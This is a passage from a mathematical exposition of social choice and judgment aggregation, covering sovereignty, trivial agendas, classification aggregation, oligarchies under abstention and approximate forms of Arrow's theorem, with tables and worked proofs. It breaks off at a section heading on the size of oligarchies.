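Sovereignty does not guarantee that we can undo the relabelling. For example, on the exclusive-or agenda, {000, 011, 101, 110}, the group could say yes on an issue exactly when voters 1 and 2 disagree about it. This parity rule of a two-member coalition is consistent, and it is sovereign because the group returns voter 1's answers whenever voter 2 submits 000. But if everyone submits the same combination, the group answers 000, so it says no even on issues where everyone says yes.

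Such a rule cannot be monotonic, because for independent rules sovereignty and monotonicity together imply the Pareto condition.

How much the weaker condition lets in varies greatly between agendas. The table counts the independent and consistent rules for three voters.

| Agenda | Pareto condition | Voter sovereignty | What a unanimous combination can become under sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
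| A and B | 7 | 7 | Only the same combination |
| Rankings of three candidates | 3 | 6 | The same or its reverse |
| Exclusive or | 4 | 28 | The same, the same with two answers reversed, or a fixed combination |
| Not both | 416 | 1,409 | The same, possibly with one or both answers changed to no |

The 28 rules for exclusive or come from taking the parity rule of each of the seven non-empty coalitions and reversing its answers on either none or two of the three issues. Voter sovereignty by itself is a weak safeguard on such agendas. On the "not both" agenda, for example, it allows the group to accept A when juror 1 alone accepts it and reject A when all three jurors accept it.

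### Two voters decide the matter

If we drop both voter sovereignty and the Pareto condition, certificate rules are possible again on every agenda, because a group can always give the same permitted answers whatever the votes. The shortest possible list of independent and consistent rules then contains certificate rules and rules that follow one voter, perhaps with a relabelling. Such lists matter for nearly consistent rules because, in a large electorate, the Pareto condition applies only to the rare profiles in which everyone agrees on an issue.

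*Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* calls an agenda *trivial* if it has no other independent and consistent rules, for any number of voters. The definition leaves open whether a dictator may use no relabellings, or reversals on some or all issues. The main theorem is that an agenda is trivial if and only if every such rule for two voters has one of the two forms. It assumes that both answers are possible on every issue and that every issue matters, meaning that changing the answer on it can turn a permitted combination into a forbidden one.

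The proof adds one voter at a time. Suppose the result holds for n voters, and take a rule for n + 1. If we fix the last voter's answers, what remains is a rule for n voters, so it follows one of them or contains a certificate. Now build a rule for two voters. The first plays the last voter, and the second casts the votes of all the others as a block. By assumption this rule has one of the two forms, and there are three cases:

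- If it follows its first voter, the last voter controls the original rule.
- If it contains a certificate, so does the original rule.
- If it follows its second voter, then for each answer the last voter gives on an issue, one of the other n voters controls the result there. A second two-voter construction shows that this is always the same voter, unless the original rule contains a certificate.

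The theorem reduces the question to a finite check, but the check grows quickly with the number of voters. With three issues, there are 4³ = 64 independent rules for one voter and 16³ = 4,096 for two.

### When one voter is enough

Checking one voter is enough if the dictator's relabelling may only keep or reverse answers and the agenda has none of three features. Each of these features allows a two-voter rule that has neither form.

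| Feature of the agenda | Two-voter rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answer: on some issue, switching to a particular answer never makes a permitted combination forbidden | Copy voter 1, but let voter 2 impose the safe answer | Publishing a ranking |
| Some non-dictatorial rule uses "and" or "or" on every issue | That rule | A and B |
| The agenda is affine | Say yes when the two votes differ, with the result reversed on some issues if necessary | Exclusive or |

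Suppose a committee of two voters compares three candidates in pairs and also decides whether to publish the result. A voter who wants to publish must submit a proper ranking, while a voter who does not may submit a cycle, so answering no on publication is always safe. The group can copy voter 1's comparisons and publish only if both voters want to. If it publishes, voter 1 wanted to publish and therefore submitted a proper ranking.

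The judges' agenda passes the one-voter test. With one judge, nine of its 64 independent rules are consistent: eight certificate rules and the rule that copies the judge. With two judges, 35 of the 4,096 independent rules are consistent: 32 certificate rules, two dictatorships and the unanimity rule. The agenda is not trivial, because the unanimity rule is neither a certificate rule nor a dictatorship.

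Rankings of three candidates also pass, because every consistent one-voter rule is a certificate rule, except the two that copy or reverse the voter's ranking. They have none of the three features. No answer is safe, because changing the yes in 100 to a no gives 000, changing the no in 011 to a yes gives 111, and the same happens on the other issues. As shown earlier, the agenda is not affine, and no non-dictatorial two-voter rule satisfying the Pareto condition works on it. This second result excludes rules that use "and" or "or" on every issue.

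So for any number of voters, every rule is a certificate rule, a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship. This is Mossel's list for three candidates, and adding the Pareto condition gives Arrow's theorem.

Dokow and Holzman call an agenda an *impossibility domain* if the Pareto condition leaves only dictatorships. Every trivial agenda is one, because the Pareto condition rules out constant functions, and with them all certificate rules, and it forces a dictator's relabelling to keep every answer. The converse holds only for agendas that pass the one-voter test. On such agendas, a failure with two voters must come from one of the three features, and each of them yields a non-dictatorial rule that satisfies the Pareto condition. (For an affine agenda, this is the parity rule of three voters.)

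Rankings of four candidates show why the converse needs the one-voter test. They form an impossibility domain, but a rule for one voter can always put candidate a first and copy the voter's order of b, c and d. Like the foundation's policy for ranking grant applications, this rule is neither a certificate rule nor a relabelled dictatorship. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* is accompanied by a version of the main results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

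### Agendas that only count the yes answers

The same method gives a complete list of rules for *symmetric* agendas, where only the number of yes answers determines whether a combination is permitted. Here m is the number of issues and w is a limit on how many answers can be yes.

| Permitted number of yes answers | Example | Independent and consistent rules |
|---|---|---|
| One out of two | Choosing between two applicants for one job | Any function for one applicant, with its mirror image for the other |
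| None or all | The same question in several languages | Any function, used on every issue |
| Any even number, or any odd number (m ≥ 3) | Whether each of two witnesses lied, and whether exactly one did | The parity rule of any coalition, reversed on some issues |
| At most w (m ≥ 3) | Funding at most two of five projects | Any functions for which w + 1 winning coalitions on different issues always share a voter |
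| At most w, or all (1 ≤ w ≤ m − 2) | Which pairs among three coins come from the same mint | Oligarchies, the always-yes rule, and rules that always answer no on at least m − w issues |
| Any other set of numbers | Hiring exactly two of four applicants | Dictatorships and certificate rules, plus inverse dictatorships if reversing every answer keeps all permitted combinations permitted |

Swapping yes and no turns the "at most" rows into the corresponding results for "at least".

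A group that can fund at most two projects can require more than two thirds of the votes for each. If three projects passed, some voter would have supported all three, but each voter may support at most two. A group that must hire exactly two of four applicants has far less freedom. It can hire the two that a dictator wants, hire the two that the dictator rejects, or always hire the same two.

Most symmetric agendas belong in the last row. With ten issues, there are 2,044 symmetric agendas on which every issue matters and can be answered either way, and all but 37 of them allow only dictatorships, inverse dictatorships and certificate rules.

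### Sorting objects into categories

Many group decisions involve questions with more than two answers. In an example from *A theorem on aggregating classifications* (Maniquet and Mongin, 2016), a panel of astronomers sorts distant bodies into stars, exoplanets, brown dwarfs and other objects. The sample is large enough that no astronomer would leave a category empty. A smaller version with three categories and four bodies shows the difficulty.

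| | Body 1 | Body 2 | Body 3 | Body 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomer 1 | star | star | exoplanet | brown dwarf |
| Astronomer 2 | star | exoplanet | star | brown dwarf |
| Astronomer 3 | brown dwarf | star | star | exoplanet |
| Majority | star | star | star | brown dwarf |

Each astronomer finds an exoplanet, but the majority finds none.

Maniquet and Mongin consider three or more categories and at least as many objects. The group must decide each object by the votes on that object alone, follow any unanimous vote, and leave no category empty. They prove that only dictatorships meet these conditions. Without the ban on empty categories, the group could decide each object by plurality.

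An earlier theorem, from Kasher and Rubinstein's *On the Question "Who is a J?"*, covers two categories. It concerns how a society might decide which of its members belong to a group J, such as a religious community, if everyone agrees that at least one member belongs and at least one does not. With three members, the permitted answers are the six binary strings whose entries are not all equal. This is also the agenda for ranking three candidates, so the theorem in that case is Arrow's.

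*Classification aggregation without unanimity* (Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues, 2023) replaces unanimity with citizen sovereignty, which here means every object can end up in every category. If there are at least two categories and more objects than categories, the group must still follow one voter, but it may first rename that voter's categories. The renaming must be the same for every object and cannot merge two categories.

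They first show that unanimous votes produce such a renaming. Suppose there are three categories and four objects, and everyone puts object 1 in category 1, object 2 in category 2 and object 3 in category 3. Every voter has then filled all the categories and may put object 4 in any of them. By sovereignty, for any category r, some votes on object 4 make the group put it there. The group must then use objects 1 to 3 to fill the other two categories. By independence, the places of these three objects do not depend on r. Since r can be any category, they must fill all three. They then use further profiles to show that the renaming is the same for every object. On the exclusive-or agenda, by contrast, the relabelling of a sovereign rule could be constant.

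This proof needs more objects than categories, so it does not apply when the numbers are equal. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) covers that case too and does not assume sovereignty. Except with two objects and two categories, there are only two kinds of rule. Either the group follows one voter with a single renaming of the categories, or every category has some object that the group always puts in it. With three or more categories, checking one voter is enough.

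Dvir Falik and Ehud Friedgut had already settled the case of equal numbers in 2014, and Filmus gives a short proof for it. Suppose a single voter sorts n objects into n categories, with exactly one object in each. Consider a table with a row for each object and a column for each category, where each entry is the category the group gives the object when the voter puts it in that column's category. Each possible vote picks one entry from each row and each column, and the picked entries must all be different. We can divide the table into n such selections, so each category appears n times. Two entries with the same category cannot lie in different rows and different columns, because the voter could then pick both. So each category fills a whole row or a whole column. Since every row crosses every column, either all the categories fill rows, and the group ignores the voter, or they all fill columns,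 and the group renames the voter's categories in the same way for every object.

With more objects than categories, say m objects, Filmus uses a counting argument instead. Suppose the group does not permanently assign any object to category r. Then there is a set of k categories such that at least m − k + 1 of the objects each go to r whenever the voter puts them in any of those k categories. The voter always puts at least k objects in those categories, and at most k − 1 objects are exceptions, so r is never empty. Comparing the sizes of these sets for different categories shows that the group permanently assigns no object to any category and that k = 1 for every r. The objects in each of the group's categories therefore come from exactly one of the voter's categories. Filmus used ChatGPT to help prove the one-voter case.

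The exception arises when a group must assign two people to a day shift and a night shift. Each voter's choice for one person determines their choice for the other, so the group can give person 1 the shift that most voters want for them and give person 2 the other shift. Cailloux and colleagues show that any function f that respects unanimity can decide person 1's shift, provided the function for person 2 is ¬f(¬x), which reverses the votes, applies f and reverses the result. With three voters, there are 64 such rules, and only three are dictatorships.

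They also contrast classification with elections, where Arrow's impossibility disappears if there are only two candidates because there is only one comparison to make. With two categories, each object must still be classified separately, so the impossibility remains once there are three objects.

I think the permanent assignments are less objectionable here than in elections. The astronomers could add a textbook example each of a star, an exoplanet and a brown dwarf to their sample, fix those three classifications, and classify every other body by plurality. This violates sovereignty only for the three added bodies, whose classifications nobody on the panel disputes.

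### Partitions without named categories

Sometimes the categories have no names, and the group only decides which objects belong together. Each voter submits an *equivalence relation*, a division of the objects into classes, and each issue is whether a given pair of objects is in the same class. The answers must be transitive, so if a belongs with b, and b with c, then a belongs with c.

Suppose voter 1 puts a, b and c in one class, voter 2 joins only a and b, and voter 3 joins only b and c. If the issues are "a with b", "b with c" and "a with c", the votes are 111, 100 and 010, and the majority answer is 110. The judges in the doctrinal paradox cast the same three votes. The agenda for three objects is the judges' agenda plus 001, because a voter may also join only a and c.

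Fishburn and Rubinstein (1986) proved in *Aggregation of equivalence relations* that, with three or more objects, the independent and consistent rules that satisfy the Pareto condition are exactly the oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the group joins two objects if and only if every member of a fixed non-empty coalition does.

The case of three objects has a short proof that needs no side condition. Suppose coalition S wins on "a with b" and T wins on "b with c". Let the members of S join a and b, and the members of T join b and c. Then exactly the voters in both coalitions join a and c. The group joins a with b and b with c, so it must also join a with c, which means S ∩ T wins on that issue. The same argument works for any two of the three issues. So if the group sometimes says yes on two issues, it sometimes says yes on the remaining one.

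In that case, let M be a smallest coalition among those that win on at least one issue. If T wins on another issue, M ∩ T wins on the remaining one and cannot be smaller than M, so T contains M. Hence M wins on the remaining issue, and repeating the argument shows that M wins on all three and lies inside every winning coalition. Let B be any coalition that contains M. Suppose the members of M join all three objects, the other members of B join only a and c, and everyone else joins nothing. The group joins a with b and b with c, so it must also join a with c, which means that B wins. The rule is therefore the oligarchy of M, or the always-yes rule if M is empty. The only other rules are those that always return no on at least two issues.

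Filmus extends this to any number of objects. The group divides the objects into fixed blocks and never joins objects from different blocks. Within each block of three or more, it uses an oligarchy, and the coalition can differ from block to block. If the coalition is empty, everything in the block is joined. In a block of two, the group can use any function of its members' judgments to decide whether to join the pair. For example, a museum sorting four coins and two vases by workshop can rule out a common workshop for coins and vases, join two coins only if both coin specialists do, and decide whether to join the vases by a majority vote of the whole staff.

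These blocks resemble those in Mossel's theorem on rankings, but they have no order, and a coalition of several people can be in charge of a large block. This is possible because the group can separate two objects whenever members of the coalition disagree. Sovereignty on every pair puts all the objects in one block and excludes the empty coalition. With three or more objects, it therefore leaves the same rules as the Pareto condition, as it does on the judges' agenda.

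An even weaker condition is enough. In *Separability and Aggregation of Equivalence Relations*, Dimitrov, Marchant and Mishra (2010) split the Pareto condition into two halves. The group must join any two objects that everyone joins, and it must separate any two that everyone separates. They show that, with three or more objects, we can replace the second half with the requirement that the group does not always put everything in one class. Some such requirement is necessary, because the rule that always joins everything satisfies the first half. Kasher and Rubinstein state the oligarchy theorem with only the first half, and mistakenly claim that this rule violates it.

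Dimitrov and colleagues also study a more permissive rule, which joins two objects whenever any voter does and then adds whatever links transitivity requires. If voter 1 joins only a and b, and voter 2 joins only b and c, the group puts all three together, although both voters separate a and c. This violates the half of the Pareto condition that requires the group to separate two objects when every voter does. The rule is also not independent, because if both voters kept all three objects apart, the group would separate a and c, even though the votes on that pair would be the same.

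## Oligarchies that arise when the group may leave issues undecided

Under every rule so far, the group answers each question yes or no. The judges' oligarchies depend on this, because the group answers "no" by default whenever the members disagree. Rankings have no safe default, so only dictatorships remain. If the group may leave a comparison undecided, it needs no default, and oligarchies become possible for rankings too.

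### Ties

Arrow required the group's indifference to be transitive, so if it ties a with b and b with c, it must tie a with c. Even one person's indifference may not be transitive. Someone may taste no difference between neighboring cups in a long row of coffees, each slightly sweeter than the last, and still prefer the first cup to the last. Frederic Schick proposed dropping the requirement to escape Arrow's theorem, and Allan Gibbard worked out the consequences around 1969, in papers that appeared only decades later. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard 2014) shows that if only strict preference has to be transitive, Arrow's other conditions imply what Gibbard calls a "liberum veto oligarchy". A fixed coalition gets its way whenever its members agree, and the group is indifferent whenever they disagree. The name refers to the old Polish parliament, where a single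 deputy could block a decision.

Here are the votes that produced the majority cycle earlier.

| | a over b? | b over c? | c over a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1: a, b, c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2: b, c, a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3: c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oligarchy of voters 1 and 2 | open | 1 | open |
| Oligarchy of all three | open | open | open |

The oligarchy of voters 1 and 2 ties a with both b and c but ranks b above c. Arrow's conditions forbid this, but Gibbard's allow it.

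To see why only oligarchies are possible, suppose that voters submit strict rankings and the rule satisfies independence and the Pareto condition. Say that a set S of voters wins for "a over b" if the group ranks a strictly above b whenever exactly the members of S do.

- If S wins for one comparison, it wins for all of them. Suppose S wins for "a over b". Let its members rank a, b, c and everyone else b, c, a. The group puts a over b because S wins, and b over c because everyone does, so it must put a over c. Only the members of S do, so S wins for "a over c". If the members of S rank c, a, b instead, the same reasoning shows that S wins for "c over b". Repeating these two steps covers every pair.
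- If S wins, so does any coalition B that contains it. Let the members of S rank a, b, c, the rest of B rank b, a, c, and everyone else rank b, c, a. The group again puts a over b and b over c, and therefore a over c, which is what exactly the members of B want.
- If S and T win, so does their overlap, by the same profile as in the proof of Arrow's theorem.

With finitely many voters, the winning coalitions are therefore exactly those that contain a single smallest coalition M. The Pareto condition ensures that M is not empty. If all members of M put a over b, the group does too, whatever the others think. Each member of M also has a veto. If one member puts b over a, the voters who favor a don't include all of M, so the group cannot put a over b.

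We can also take an undecided comparison to mean that the group has no view. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis, 2026) notes that oligarchies arise both when indifference is intransitive and when preferences are transitive but leave some pairs unranked.

### Voters without an opinion

Gärdenfors, in *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences* (2006), carried the idea over to judgment aggregation. He calls the demand that a group settle every proposition "strong and unnatural", since a group whose members have no opinion on something has no reason to decide it. In his model, both the voters and the group may abstain. Each voter's accepted propositions must be consistent and must include their logical consequences. He asks the following of the group:

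- It accepts whatever every voter accepts.
- It accepts the consequences of what it accepts, and never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- Its view of a proposition depends only on who accepts the proposition and who accepts its negation.

Gärdenfors also assumes that for every proposition that logic alone doesn't settle, the agenda contains another that is logically independent of it. Only an infinite agenda can meet this condition, so no court's agenda does. He defends the condition as an idealization of a society's freedom to raise new arguments.

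The extra propositions allow a short proof that the overlap of two decisive coalitions is also decisive. A coalition is *decisive* if the group accepts anything that all the coalition's members accept. Suppose S and T are decisive, and everyone in S ∩ T accepts that there was a valid contract. Suppose also that the other members of S accept an unrelated proposition, such as "it rained that day", and the other members of T accept its negation. Then everyone in S accepts "there was a contract or it rained", and everyone in T accepts "there was a contract or it did not rain". The group must accept both statements, which together entail that there was a contract, so it must accept that too.

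If the electorate is finite, there is again a smallest decisive coalition. Gärdenfors's theorem does not settle whether the group also accepts things on which the coalition's members disagree. Rules that allow this are *weak oligarchies*. In a *strong oligarchy*, the group accepts exactly what all the coalition's members accept.

If the group ignores abstentions to avoid stalemate, accepting whatever someone accepts and nobody rejects, its judgments can be inconsistent. Suppose voter 1's only opinion is that a is better than b, voter 2's is that b is better than c, and voter 3's is that c is better than a. Nobody rejects any of these judgments, so the group accepts all three, which form a cycle.

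### Accepting what follows

In *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, circulated in 2006 and published in 2008, Dietrich and List ask even less of the group. They require only *deductive closure*, which means that the group accepts every proposition on the agenda that follows from those it accepts. A group that accepts nothing meets this requirement. They don't require consistency, but it follows anyway, because an inconsistent set entails everything, so a deductively closed group that contradicted itself would have to accept every proposition and its negation.

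Their main theorem is that, for three or more voters, the strong oligarchies are the only independent and deductively closed rules that satisfy the Pareto condition if and only if the agenda is totally blocked and not affine. This is the earlier agenda test, which identifies when only dictatorships remain if the group must answer every question. Rankings meet both conditions, and for rankings deductive closure amounts to transitive strict preference, so the theorem yields a result close to Gibbard's.

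The conclusion still holds if voters may abstain too, and it applies to Gärdenfors's agenda. His conditions therefore imply that the oligarchy is strong, although he proved only the weak version. A member of a strong oligarchy who has no opinion on a question prevents the group from deciding it, just as one who disagrees with the other members does.

Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, reached closely related results independently, and the two pairs presented their work at the same Yale workshop in September 2006. Dokow and Holzman show that when abstentions are allowed, the agenda conditions that would otherwise lead to dictatorship lead to oligarchy instead, and they derive both Arrow's theorem and Gibbard's from this. The same conditions are necessary and sufficient for an oligarchy result in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023), where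 voters report how confident they are in each proposition and the group must turn these reports into beliefs.

The judges' agenda is not totally blocked, so it allows other rules, including the oligarchies described earlier, which default to "no". In the doctrinal paradox, the judges answered 111, 100 and 010, and the two kinds of oligarchy treat these votes differently.

| Members | With default "no" | Without a default |
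|---|---|---|
| Judges 1 and 2 | contract, no breach, not liable | contract, breach open, liability open |
| Judges 2 and 3 | no contract, no breach, not liable | contract open, breach open, not liable |
| All three | no contract, no breach, not liable | everything open |

Without a default, judges 2 and 3 together find the defendant not liable but leave open which premise fails. An oligarchy with a default is a weak oligarchy, because the group accepts a "no" even if only one member supports it.

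Dietrich and List give a way to construct rules that are not oligarchies on agendas like this one. In the judges' case, the court says no whenever judge 1 does, and says yes only if all the judges do. If judge 1 says yes and a colleague says no, the question stays open. Under the stronger requirement that the group treat every proposition exactly as it treats its negation, even the judges' agenda allows only strong oligarchies.

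### Why completeness brings the dictator back

When the members of a strong oligarchy disagree on a question, neither the yes coalition nor the no coalition wins, so the question stays open. If the group must answer every question, one of the two coalitions has to win. This extra property turned a filter into an ultrafilter in the proof of Arrow's theorem, and only an oligarchy with a single member has it.

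Adding a tie-breaker doesn't help. Suppose voter 1 ranks c, a, b, voter 2 ranks b, c, a, and the group breaks their ties alphabetically. Both voters put c over a, so the group does too. They disagree about the other two pairs, so the group puts a over b and b over c, which creates a cycle. Arrow's theorem implies that any other fixed way to break ties also fails at some profile.

The group could instead fill in the ranking as a whole, by keeping every comparison on which voters 1 and 2 agree and then repeatedly taking the alphabetically first candidate that no remaining candidate beats. Here this gives b, c, a. This rule always produces a proper ranking and is a weak oligarchy, but it is not independent. If voter 1 had ranked the candidates a, b, c and voter 2 had ranked them b, a, c, they would have disagreed about a and b in the same way, but the group would have ranked a above b.

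### How much stays open

As on the judges' agenda, the only anonymous oligarchy is the one that includes all voters. Dietrich and List state this as a corollary, and Gärdenfors similarly finds that only the whole electorate can be decisive if all voters count equally. No anonymous rule meets Arrow's conditions when a group must rank three or more candidates completely, so letting the group leave issues undecided makes equal treatment of voters possible. How much it leaves undecided depends on how often voters disagree.

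Christoff and Grossi (2017), in *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy*, measure a rule's "undecisiveness" on an issue by counting the profiles at which the group abstains. With three voters and three candidates, the unanimity rule leaves a given pair of candidates unranked at 162 of the 216 profiles. If each voter picks a ranking independently and uniformly at random, the k members of an oligarchy agree on a given pair with probability 2/2ᵏ, because they all choose either of the two possible orders with probability 1/2ᵏ. They agree on none of the three pairs with probability 1 − 6/2ᵏ + 6/3ᵏ, and on the whole ranking with probability 6/6ᵏ.

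| Members of the oligarchy | A given pair stays open | All three pairs stay open | The group has a full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 75% | 47.2% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 83.7% | 0.08% |
| 9 | 99.6% | 98.9% | 0.00006% |

The first column of results does not depend on the number of candidates. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and an oligarchy of five leaves about 42 of them undecided on average.

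Real voters agree more than random ones, but large oligarchies remain indecisive. A nine-member oligarchy leaves the comparison between two candidates open 61 percent of the time if each member independently has a 90 percent chance of preferring the better one. Christoff and Grossi prove that majority voting minimizes undecisiveness among rules that set the same threshold for every issue and for yes and no. But majority voting can produce the contradictions that the group wanted to avoid.

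Whether an oligarchy is acceptable depends on what happens when an issue is left undecided. A scientific panel that reports only the findings all its members share can reasonably say nothing on the rest, and Gärdenfors's case against completeness fits it well. If a court leaves liability open, however, the defendant does not pay, so the default has the same effect as a denial of liability. If a committee cannot rank a reform against the existing policy, the existing policy usually continues, and each member who prefers it can keep it in place alone. Gibbard regarded the oligarchy as no less embarrassing than Arrow's dictator, and this seems right for groups that have to act.

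### Accepting more than one answer

Fioravanti and colleagues study the opposite relaxation, in which the group may accept more than any voter does. They return to the problem of sorting objects into categories without leaving a category empty, where independence and unanimity force a dictatorship. Each voter still puts each object in one category, but the group may put it in several. If every category accepted for an object must have a supporter whose classification alone is enough to place the object there, the result is what they call a *junta rule*. Under such a rule, each pair of object and category has a fixed coalition, and any one of its members can place the object in that category. The only anonymous junta rule places an object in every category that any voter chooses for it. An astronomical catalog compiled this way would classify every body, but it might list a disputed one as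 a star, an exoplanet and a brown dwarf at once.

### Giving up deductive closure

Dietrich and List conclude that a group that wants more than an oligarchy must give up either deductive closure or, preferably, independence. Suppose a court of five judges accepts a proposition or its negation only if at least four of them do, and otherwise leaves it open. One judge rejects the contract and another rejects the breach, so both reject liability, while the other three accept all three propositions. The court then finds a valid contract and a breach, which together entail liability, but it leaves liability open because only three judges support it. This violates deductive closure, but the court never contradicts itself, because any three coalitions of four share a judge. No judge has a veto, all count equally, and with random votes the court settles each premise 37.5 percent of the time, compared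 with 6.25 percent under unanimity.

The same threshold works for five voters who compare up to four candidates, if we require only that the group's strict preferences contain no cycle. It can fail with five candidates. Suppose the first voter ranks them a, b, c, d, e, and each later voter's ranking moves the previous voter's top candidate to the bottom. Then four of the five voters support each step of a cycle through all five candidates.

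## How the short list of exact rules sets the question of approximation

The theorems so far show that every independent rule that is not on the list for its agenda fails at some profile. A single failure may hardly matter. Twenty voters who rank three candidates have 6²⁰ possible profiles, about 3.7 quadrillion, so a group whose rule produced a cycle at only one of them would almost certainly never see it. Mossel concedes that if failures were this rare, one could argue that Arrow's theorem does not hold in practice. Whether groups can avoid the theorems' consequences in this way depends on how many profiles a rule fails at, and on whether a rule that rarely fails must be close to one on the list.

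### Measuring failure

Counting profiles amounts to treating them all as equally likely. Under this assumption, called *impartial culture*, each voter independently draws a permitted combination of answers uniformly at random. On the judges' agenda, it is as if each judge decided A and B by flipping a coin for each. Nehama uses this assumption to define two measures.

The *inconsistency index* of a rule is the probability that the group's answers are not permitted. It is zero exactly when the rule is consistent.

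The *dependency index* measures how much the group's answer on one issue depends on votes about other issues. Suppose we draw a profile at random, keep every voter's answer on one issue, and redraw each voter's other answers from the permitted combinations that contain the kept answer. The index for that issue is the probability that the group's answer on it changes. The index of the rule is the largest of these probabilities over all issues, and it is zero exactly when the rule is independent.

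The *distance* between two rules is the probability that they give different answers on at least one issue. Two rules are ε-close if their distance is at most ε, and ε-far otherwise.

A rule that is ε-close to a consistent rule has an inconsistency index of at most ε, because it can be inconsistent only at profiles where the two rules differ. So every rule close to one on the list is nearly consistent. The harder question is whether every independent rule with a small inconsistency index is close to one on the list. Changing such a rule's answers at the few profiles where it is inconsistent always gives a nearby consistent rule, but that rule is usually no longer independent, and so not on the list.

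### Three judges, two ways to fail

Majority voting on each issue is inconsistent at six of the three judges' 64 profiles, so its inconsistency index is 6/64 = 3/32. The group is inconsistent only if it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. If all three judges accept one premise, their votes on the conclusion match their votes on the other premise, so the group is consistent. Inconsistency therefore requires exactly two judges to accept A and a different pair to accept B. There are three choices for the first pair and two for the second, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 such profiles. The dependency index is zero because the votes on each issue alone decide that issue.

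Premise-based voting has the opposite faults. The group deduces the conclusion from its answers on the premises, so the inconsistency index is zero. Its answer on each premise depends only on the votes on that premise, so only the conclusion contributes to the dependency index. Each judge accepts the conclusion with probability 1/4. A judge who rejects it is equally likely to have answered 000, 010 or 100.

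| Judges who accept liability | Probability | Chance that the group finds liability | Chance that redrawing changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/64 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9/64 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 27/64 | 2/9 | 28/81 |
| 0 | 27/64 | 0 | 0 |

Only the third row needs a calculation. If exactly one judge accepts liability, each premise needs one more vote. The other two judges have 3 × 3 = 9 equally likely pairs of answers, and the group finds liability only in the two pairs where one of them accepts just A and the other just B. Redrawing can change the verdict from yes to no or from no to yes, so it does so with probability 2 × 2/9 × 7/9 = 28/81. The dependency index is therefore 27/64 × 28/81 = 7/48.

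The two rules disagree at exactly the six profiles, out of 64, where majority voting is inconsistent, so their distance is 3/32. No independent rule is closer to premise-based voting. Exactly one judge accepts liability in 27 of the 64 profiles, and there an independent rule cannot take the judges' views on the premises into account when it decides liability. Its better choice is to reject liability, which differs from premise-based voting in two-ninths of these profiles, so the distance is at least 27/64 × 2/9 = 3/32.

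The exact rules closest to majority voting on each issue are the oligarchies of two judges, and each differs from it at 28 of the 64 profiles. A rule can therefore have an inconsistency index of 3/32 and still be at distance 7/16 from the nearest exact rule. An approximation theorem has to show that this distance approaches zero as the inconsistency index does.

Adding judges makes majority voting more inconsistent. For an odd number of judges, the majorities on A and B are independent and each is a yes with probability 1/2, so the group accepts both premises with probability 1/4. If a majority accepts liability, the same judges form a majority for each premise. The inconsistency index is therefore 1/4 minus the probability that a majority accepts liability. Each judge accepts liability with probability 1/4, so by the law of large numbers that probability goes to zero as the court grows,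 and the index tends to 1/4. It is 14.6 percent for five judges and 20.1 percent for nine. Premise-based voting also gets worse, at least at first, since its dependency index rises from 14.6 percent with three judges to 18.4 percent with five.

### Why the Pareto condition stops working

The Pareto condition reduced the list for rankings to dictatorships. It constrains the group's ranking of a pair only when all voters agree on that pair, which with twenty voters happens at one profile in 524,288. On all other profiles, it allows any ranking of the pair.

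Suppose the group ranks three candidates a, b, c in that order whatever the voters think, except that it follows the voters on any pair where they are unanimous. This rule is independent and satisfies the Pareto condition. It produces a cycle only if every voter puts c above a and the voters are unanimous on neither of the other pairs. With n voters, the probability is

2⁻ⁿ − 2 × 3⁻ⁿ + 6⁻ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that everyone puts c above a, the second subtracts the cases where everyone ranks a last or everyone ranks c first, and the third corrects for double counting. With twenty voters, the result is less than one in a million. Yet the rule disagrees with every dictatorship at about five profiles in six, because a dictator chooses the ranking a, b, c at only one profile in six. The exact rules near it are all certificate rules, such as the constant rule that always returns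 a, b, c.

Filmus makes this point with a similar rule for sorting objects into categories, in which the group follows unanimous votes and otherwise makes fixed assignments that fill every category. An approximation theorem therefore needs the full list of exact rules, including the constant rules and the certificate rules, not just those that satisfy the Pareto condition. This is why Mossel and Filmus first had to classify the exact rules without that condition.

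Voter sovereignty fails in the same way on the judges' agenda. Suppose a court of nine finds a valid contract (A) only if all nine judges do, finds liability only if all nine do, and decides breach (B) by majority. All three functions are sovereign, monotonic and Pareto. The court contradicts the law only when all nine judges find a contract and a majority, but not all, find a breach, which happens at about one profile in a thousand. No oligarchy is close to this rule, because an oligarchy accepts A and B equally often, while this court accepts A at one profile in 512 and B at half of them. The rule is close to the certificate rule that always rejects A and liability.

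The remedy is to require that the rule be *far from constant*, meaning that on each issue both answers occur with probability greater than ε. Mossel's argument shows why this condition is the right substitute for voter sovereignty. Suppose F is far from constant and ε-close to an exact rule G. If G always gave the same answer on some issue, F would give the other answer at no more than an ε share of the profiles, which contradicts the assumption. So G satisfies voter sovereignty, and the exact theorem applies to it. For three candidates, G is then a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship. On the judges' agenda, it is enough that F's answer to each premise is yes at more than an ε share of the profiles. G is then an oligarchy, possibly the empty one, whose answer is always yes.

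Requiring a rule to be far from constant does not exclude inverse dictatorships, and once rare cycles are allowed, the Pareto condition does not exclude rules close to them. For example, a rule for twenty voters can contradict voter 1 on every pair except those on which all twenty agree. This rule satisfies the Pareto condition and produces a cycle in fewer than one in 100,000 profiles.

Conditions about rare profiles lose their effect under approximation, but monotonicity keeps its effect because it constrains every profile. Suppose the other voters' votes on a pair are fixed. An inverse dictatorship of voter 1 returns yes when voter 1 votes no, and no when voter 1 votes yes. A monotonic function cannot do both, so it differs from the inverse dictatorship on at least one of these two lists of votes. This is true whatever the others' votes are, so the two functions differ on at least half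 of all lists.

### How large an oligarchy can be

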